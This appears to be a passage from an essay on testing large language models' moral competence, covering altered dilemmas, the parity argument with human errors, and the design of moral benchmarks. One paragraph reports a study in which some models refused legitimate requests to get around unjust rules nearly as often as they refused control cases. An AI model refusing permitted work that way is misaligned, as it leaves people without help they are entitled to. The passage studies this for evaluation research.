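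| Correct on the altered version | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| Wrong on the altered version | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 18% |

Because we start at 50%, the new confidence is the first percentage divided by the sum of the first two. A correct answer to the altered version raises our confidence to 80 ÷ (80 + 10), or 89%, while a correct answer to the famous dilemma raises it only to 95 ÷ (95 + 90), or 51%. The second result is weak evidence because a model would probably answer the famous dilemma correctly under either explanation.

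Suppose the parity argument persuades us that even a model that weighs the facts would miss the change 50% of the time, rather than 20%. An error would then lower our confidence that the model weighs the facts to 36%, instead of 18%. But the argument doesn't make a correct answer to the famous dilemma any stronger as evidence, so that answer still leaves our confidence at 51%.

This objection to the parity argument therefore holds, but only for famous dilemmas. A model may have other successes that recall can't easily explain. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues, partly from test cases that his group generated, that current models are much closer to some parts of moral competence than people generally believe. People can also answer textbook dilemmas well from recall, so a medical student's correct answer to the standard transfusion case should not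 impress us much either.

Grzankowski and colleagues point out that changing only the characters' names may not make a case new enough, because a model could still answer from memory of a similar question in its training data. Altered dilemmas partly avoid this problem. Remembering the original makes the correct answer harder to give, so a model that answers correctly can't be relying on the original verdict. This advantage disappears once the altered version becomes well known too, as has happened with the surgeon riddle.

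### Noticing as part of moral competence

Millière and Rathkopf count an obstacle as external only if it is conceptually independent of the capacity in question. A model's trouble with the letters in "strawberry" meets this condition. Overlooking a parent's consent may not, because noticing consent does not seem independent of a doctor's moral competence.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) counts noticing as part of moral competence. It assesses five abilities: identifying morally relevant features, judging their importance, connecting them to moral reasons, combining them into a coherent judgement, and recognizing when more information is needed. The paper criticizes existing tests for relying too heavily on ready-made scenarios that highlight the moral features. Lazar, who worked on the study, argues that anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than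 500 words has already done most of the noticing.

If they are right, a model that misses the consent has failed at part of moral competence, and we can't use the parity argument to excuse the failure as external to that competence. We can still use the argument to ask what we would conclude about a person who made the same mistake. We judge a doctor who never considers what parents want differently from one who misreads a consent form at the end of a long shift. The second doctor has made a morally serious mistake but is not indifferent to consent.

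Two further tests could show which doctor the model resembles. Researchers could change morally unimportant facts in the same famous story and ask about those. If the model missed them as often as it missed the consent, its moral error would be one result of a weakness in reading familiar stories. Researchers could also point out the consent and ask for a new recommendation. If the model withdrew its advice for the right reason, that would show it could weigh consent once it noticed it. A model that still recommended an override would have a more serious deficit.

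The evidence on whether models notice the relevant features of a case is mixed. Lazar describes two experiments. In the first, with 12 cases, judges who didn't know who had written each analysis rated the models' work at least as highly as people's, but the models' performance fell relative to people's when the researchers added irrelevant material. In the second, with 1,000 generated cases, irrelevant details and a surrounding chat did little to stop models from identifying the relevant features. Lazar concludes that models are better than people, including philosophers, at noticing these features in short written cases, but concedes that the test may be too easy to reveal differences.

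These experiments test something different from an altered dilemma, because a newly generated case has no famous verdict that a model might repeat despite the facts. A model could pick out every relevant feature of a new case and still overlook the parents' consent in an altered version of a story it has seen many times.

### A roadmap for testing

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities propose tests that check more than whether a model's answers are acceptable. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, the paper's central distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is basing those answers on morally relevant considerations.

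Haas and colleagues identify three problems for testers. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data without doing any moral reasoning of its own. They recommend replacing tests written to expose human biases with new questions designed to expose models' failures. They also recommend repeating each scenario in different wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was open-ended or multiple choice.

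The second problem is that moral judgement depends on many considerations, some of which matter only in certain contexts. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore want researchers to be able to vary a range of details in each test question, both morally relevant and irrelevant. An altered dilemma is one such variation, in which the changed detail settles the case.

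Moore and Gottlieb's slides on the proposal include a pair of this kind. A man doesn't know he is infertile, and he and his wife want a child. In one version, his father offers to help but insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, his father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's full knowledge and consent. The family relationships are the same in both versions, so a model that reacted only to those relationships would condemn both.

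The third problem is that moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life. Better questions alone can't solve this, and Haas and colleagues suggest it may take an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. May doubts that current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

Later work qualifies the proposal more than it rejects it. Freire and colleagues question whether the term "moral competence" suits models at all. They argue that current models lack it if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Even under a less demanding definition, they consider the third problem the most serious, because a model can produce answers from several incompatible moral viewpoints without holding any of them.

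Libert and colleagues accept the distinction between performance and competence but want to measure competence without relying on human judgements of what is right. They propose four conditions:

- A verdict should stay the same when only the wording changes.
- As the stakes rise, it may change once, but it should not swing back and forth.
- The model should decide the same way on most runs, instead of splitting evenly.
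- It should not choose an option when everyone affected prefers another that the relevant authorities allow.

None of the nine models met these conditions across all three jobs. Libert and colleagues conclude that agents based on such models aren't yet the kind of thing that can meaningfully be aligned with human values.

That conclusion is too strong without human results. People's moral judgements also change with irrelevant features, such as the order in which they read two dilemmas, yet we still think people can follow moral principles. A human comparison group could show how much people's verdicts change when only the wording does, without anyone having to decide which verdicts are right. The first three conditions are also easy to meet without moral understanding. A model that always waited for human instructions would meet them, and only the fourth would reveal that it lacked this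 understanding.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), from Lazar's group, illustrates how much a missing human comparison can matter. On a test called MoReBench, the best models met about 60% to 70% of the criteria that philosophers had written for analysing moral cases. These seemingly mediocre scores don't show how models compare with philosophers, because the philosophers wrote criteria instead of answering the question put to the models. When the group asked models to write criteria too, the models' scores rose as high as 89%. Lazar takes this as evidence that moral reasoning about single written cases is a solved or solvable problem. The result is better evidence that the original scores were hard to interpret, since a model can write an excellent list of considerations and still fail to apply one of them.

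### Crediting a capacity and relying on a system

"Is this model morally competent?" and "Should a hospital use it?" call for different human comparisons.

A model that misses a certain kind of change to a familiar question may still be competent if ordinary people miss it about as often. But competence is what a system can do in good conditions, so researchers also need results from people who have time to read the case and know that details matter. If these people almost never make an error that a model keeps making in equally good conditions, ordinary people's carelessness no longer excuses the model's error.

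A hospital should compare the model with the professional who would otherwise give the advice under the usual checks. It matters little to a patient that the average person would also have overlooked the consent. For everyday advice, the realistic alternative may be a friend, in which case the average person is a reasonable standard.

The professional standard may be fair even if it demands more consistency from a model than people achieve. Lazar argues that institutions hold people accountable and other people enforce shared norms, which limits people's inconsistency. A model working without such checks may need to be more consistent on its own.

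Human review of a model's advice is not always an adequate check. Freire and colleagues describe three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people took an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test and could consult an AI assistant. Faulty advice made people less accurate than they were without it. Consulting the assistant also made them more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Doctors might be better at spotting bad medical advice, but a hospital would have to test this before relying on it.

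Haas and colleagues argue that moral competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. This makes sense for a model that gives advice on many subjects, because nobody can test every situation in advance. But a system can be reliable without being morally competent. A hospital could rely on a simple program that stops a procedure whenever a consent form is missing, even though the program doesn't understand consent. The hospital could also reject a morally competent model because it lapsed too often.

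### What a moral test should report

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests focus mainly on whether models can match human judgements. A test built on altered dilemmas could reveal more if it reported results for several versions of each case.

| Item | Example | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The parents refuse the transfusion | Handling the dilemma from treating every such case as settled |
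| Decisive change | The parents have consented | Weighing the facts from recalling the verdict |
| Irrelevant change | The parents refuse, and it is a Tuesday | Responding to relevant facts from responding to any change |
| New setting | Another family and treatment, with consent given | Interference from the famous case from inability to judge it |
| Knowledge check | "Did the parents agree?" | Not taking in the consent from not using it |

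The main score should be the share of pairs in which the model correctly answers both the original question and the version with the decisive change. A model that always gave the canonical answer would get half of these items right but none of the pairs.

Another of Lazar's studies shows why a test needs both cases where a model should help and cases where it should refuse. The researchers asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and included control cases in which the model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, while xAI's Grok seldom refused in either. A test with only the bad rules would have made Grok look like a good judge of when a rule deserves obedience, and a test with only the control cases would have done the same for the GPT models.

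The report should therefore give the rate of false alarms alongside the rate of missed changes. In a moral test, a model raises a false alarm if it treats an irrelevant change as decisive or declares a real dilemma settled. Without this rate, developers could improve a model's score by training it to expect an alteration in every famous case.

Researchers should ask the knowledge-check question in a separate conversation that contains the same case, so that the question can't prompt the model to reconsider its verdict. They should also state which model and reasoning setting they used, and how much the results changed with rewording.

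The human group should consist of people who know the originals, such as doctors or medical students who have studied the transfusion case. The people and the model should also be tested under matching conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people in such comparisons may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while models get none. Suppose 10% of the medical students recommended overriding parents who had consented, and a model did so 12% of the time. These errors would then be no more reason to deny moral competence to the model than to the students. If the model did so 60% of the time, the parity argument would not excuse its errors.
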